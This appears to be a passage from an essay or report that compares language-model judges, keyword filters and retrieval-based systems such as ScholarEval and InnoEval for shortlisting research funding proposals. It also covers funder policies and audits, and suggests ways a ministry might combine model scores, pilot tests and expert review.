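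An Indian test shows why it is worth comparing a language model with a cruder filter. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) used 959 proposals to a national programme, of which a committee had sent 323 on to expert review. A language model kept 46% of those 323 and 15% of the rest, while a hand-made list of keywords kept 79% and 18%. The model's threshold was too high, but the model was also worse at telling the two groups apart (*d* = 0.9, compared with 1.7 for the keywords).

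The filters there mainly had to judge whether a proposal fitted the programme's priorities, and keywords are better suited to that than to judging quality. The people who made the keyword list may also have tailored it to this one call, and the language-model filter included fixed rules that rejected any proposal containing certain phrases. Still, a ministry that had tested only the language model would not have known that the cheaper keyword list did better.

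MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social aim, offers a rare example from outside science. Its tool passes clear successes, fails clear failures, and sends everything else to staff. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports an audit of 80 automatic decisions, in which people agreed with 70. The tool had passed eight projects that people would have failed and failed two that people passed, though on a second look people sided with the tool on one of those two. The figures are reassuring, but MIT Solve did not say how many of the 80 decisions were rejections, so readers cannot calculate an error rate for rejections.

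*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* tested six fairly small models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's scores, averaged over ten readings, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. The study suggests using such scores to quickly reject the weakest applications. If the reviewers' average is the standard and both sets of scores follow bell curves, rejecting the lowest-scoring 10% would lose about 3% of the best 5% of applications. Rejecting half, as CRANE did with its own tool, would lose about 29% of them.

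Most funders are more cautious than CRANE. The European Research Council (ERC) forbids its reviewers from using AI to assess a proposal's merit or to summarise it instead of reading it, even on a private computer from which nothing can leak. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026) explains that forming a judgment is the reviewer's task. The rule applies to reviewers, so it would not stop a funder from testing a filter in a hidden run.

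In September 2026 the ERC and Science Europe, an association of research organisations, brought together representatives of more than 40 funders and research bodies. Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI* reports that twenty organisations said they were using or exploring ways to manage demand, such as caps on applications. It lists AI-assisted screening and lotteries among the more experimental measures. But funders have reason to hurry. UKRI, Britain's main public funder, has promised to cut processing times sharply by 2031, according to *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026).

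### Making the judge better

If the trial goes badly, the ministry can try to improve its judge before giving up on it. A stricter prompt mostly moves the threshold for passing, so the ministry needs a change that improves how the judge ranks proposals.

One option is to have the judge search the literature. *SCHOLAREVAL* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes ScholarEval, a system that splits a proposal into its methods and looks for papers that used something similar. It summarises whether those attempts worked, then compares the proposal's contributions with earlier ones. The researchers tested it on 117 ideas from AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology, using 1,076 points that expert reviewers had made about them. A model scored from 1 to 5 how well each system's evaluation covered those points.

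Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.18 alone and 2.77 as part of ScholarEval. The gain was largest in ecology, from 2.11 to 2.90, so it isn't limited to machine learning. Experts who tried the system on their own ideas found it more useful than a commercial research tool (7.8 versus 6.6 out of 10). An evaluation can take 12 minutes and cost up to $3, or up to $3,000 for the ministry's pool.

But a judge can mention the right points without weighing them properly, and ScholarEval barely separated sound from unsound proposals in SoundnessBench. Moussa and colleagues also warn that ScholarEval may misjudge a method that the literature has not yet proven. It is therefore least dependable in fields with little literature.

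*InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds simulated reviewers. The system searches papers, websites and code, then has one model play five reviewers with different backgrounds. Each reviewer sees only the evidence that someone with that background would be likely to know, and scores the idea on five criteria. The test ideas came from machine-learning papers with known conference decisions. Every system in the table used DeepSeek-V3.2.

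| Task | Guessing | Model alone | ScholarEval | InnoEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs with clearly different decisions | 50% | 46.5% | 74.4% | 80.8% |
| Pairs with neighbouring decisions | 50% | 40.5% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Picking the best of four | 25% | 36.6% | 49.4% | 65.1% |

The gains over the model alone look very large, partly because the model alone did worse than guessing on pairs. On the pairs with neighbouring decisions, which are closest to the choices made in shortlisting, InnoEval beat guessing by 13 points and ScholarEval beat it by 10, a difference of only six pairs out of 200. InnoEval's advantage in picking the best of four is less likely to be luck, because it made 27 more correct choices out of 172.

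Simply adding search results to the prompt did not help on any of the three tasks, so the benefit comes from how a system organises the evidence. Using different reviewer roles also helped more than asking the same model repeatedly, although a single role produced worse rankings than no role. InnoEval costs $0.42 per idea, so the ministry would pay $420 for the whole pool. Nobody has shown that it works outside machine learning, and the web holds far more discussion and code about machine learning than about rice.

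The ministry also has 90 expert labels of its own, which are too few to train a judge. Showing them to the judge as examples is risky, because in TASTE such examples improved some models and made others worse. It is safer to use some of the labels to choose between several judges and set the threshold. The ministry should then test the chosen judge on labels it has held back, because that judge may have scored best partly by luck.

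Cheap pilot tests could do more than any of these. The ministry might try 100 shortlisted proposals in pots of flooded soil and measure the gas for a few weeks. Suppose the pot results had a correlation of 0.6 with the results of full field trials (an assumed figure), and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.35. By the bell-curve arithmetic used earlier, the proposal with the best pot result would be about 2.0 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.1 for the judge's first choice out of 1,000. A judge with a correlation of 0.59 would do slightly worse on its own than this combination. Pot tests can't show whether farmers would adopt a method, and some fields have no equivalent test. Where one exists, a mediocre judge may be enough, because it only has to reduce the pool to an affordable number of tests.

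### Using models to raise objections

A model that ranks badly may still find problems that people miss. The best evidence comes from finished papers. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 drafts that academics had sent to a Harvard service for paid, anonymous reviews. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of every draft, and former journal editors compared a sample, without knowing which was which. The AI reviews did better on every measure, invented no sources, and made incorrect claims roughly a third as often as the human reviews.

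The service asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft and tells them not to dwell on whether it meets a particular standard. The experiment therefore compared the quality of advice. A model could write excellent advice on all 1,000 rice proposals without being able to identify which ten to try.

Good advice can still help people who make the choice themselves. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. Stanford Impact Labs ran its usual selection of proposals and showed AI reports to the decision makers shortly before they settled the shortlist. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* says the reports raised points that reviewers had missed and influenced some marginal decisions, but it does not measure whether the decisions improved.

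Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, proposes a similar division of labour for papers. People would read a 1,500-word brief and judge whether the work is worth doing, and models would recompute the statistics and rerun the code. Kostakos offers no evidence that people are better at judging worth, and argues that they should decide because they have to live with the outcome. An untested proposal has no results to recompute, but a model can check its costs, its citations and whether its planned trial measures the right thing.

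Someone also has to check the filter's objections. In 53% of the cases where MIT Solve's tool and its staff both rejected a project, the staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong. Objections can also sway people more than they should. The "la Caixa" reviewers worried that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal made it hard to read neutrally.

The ministry's experts could therefore score each proposal first, then read the model's strongest objection and decide whether to change their score. If the ministry keeps both scores, the field trials will show which set was more accurate, although ten trials can reveal only a large difference.
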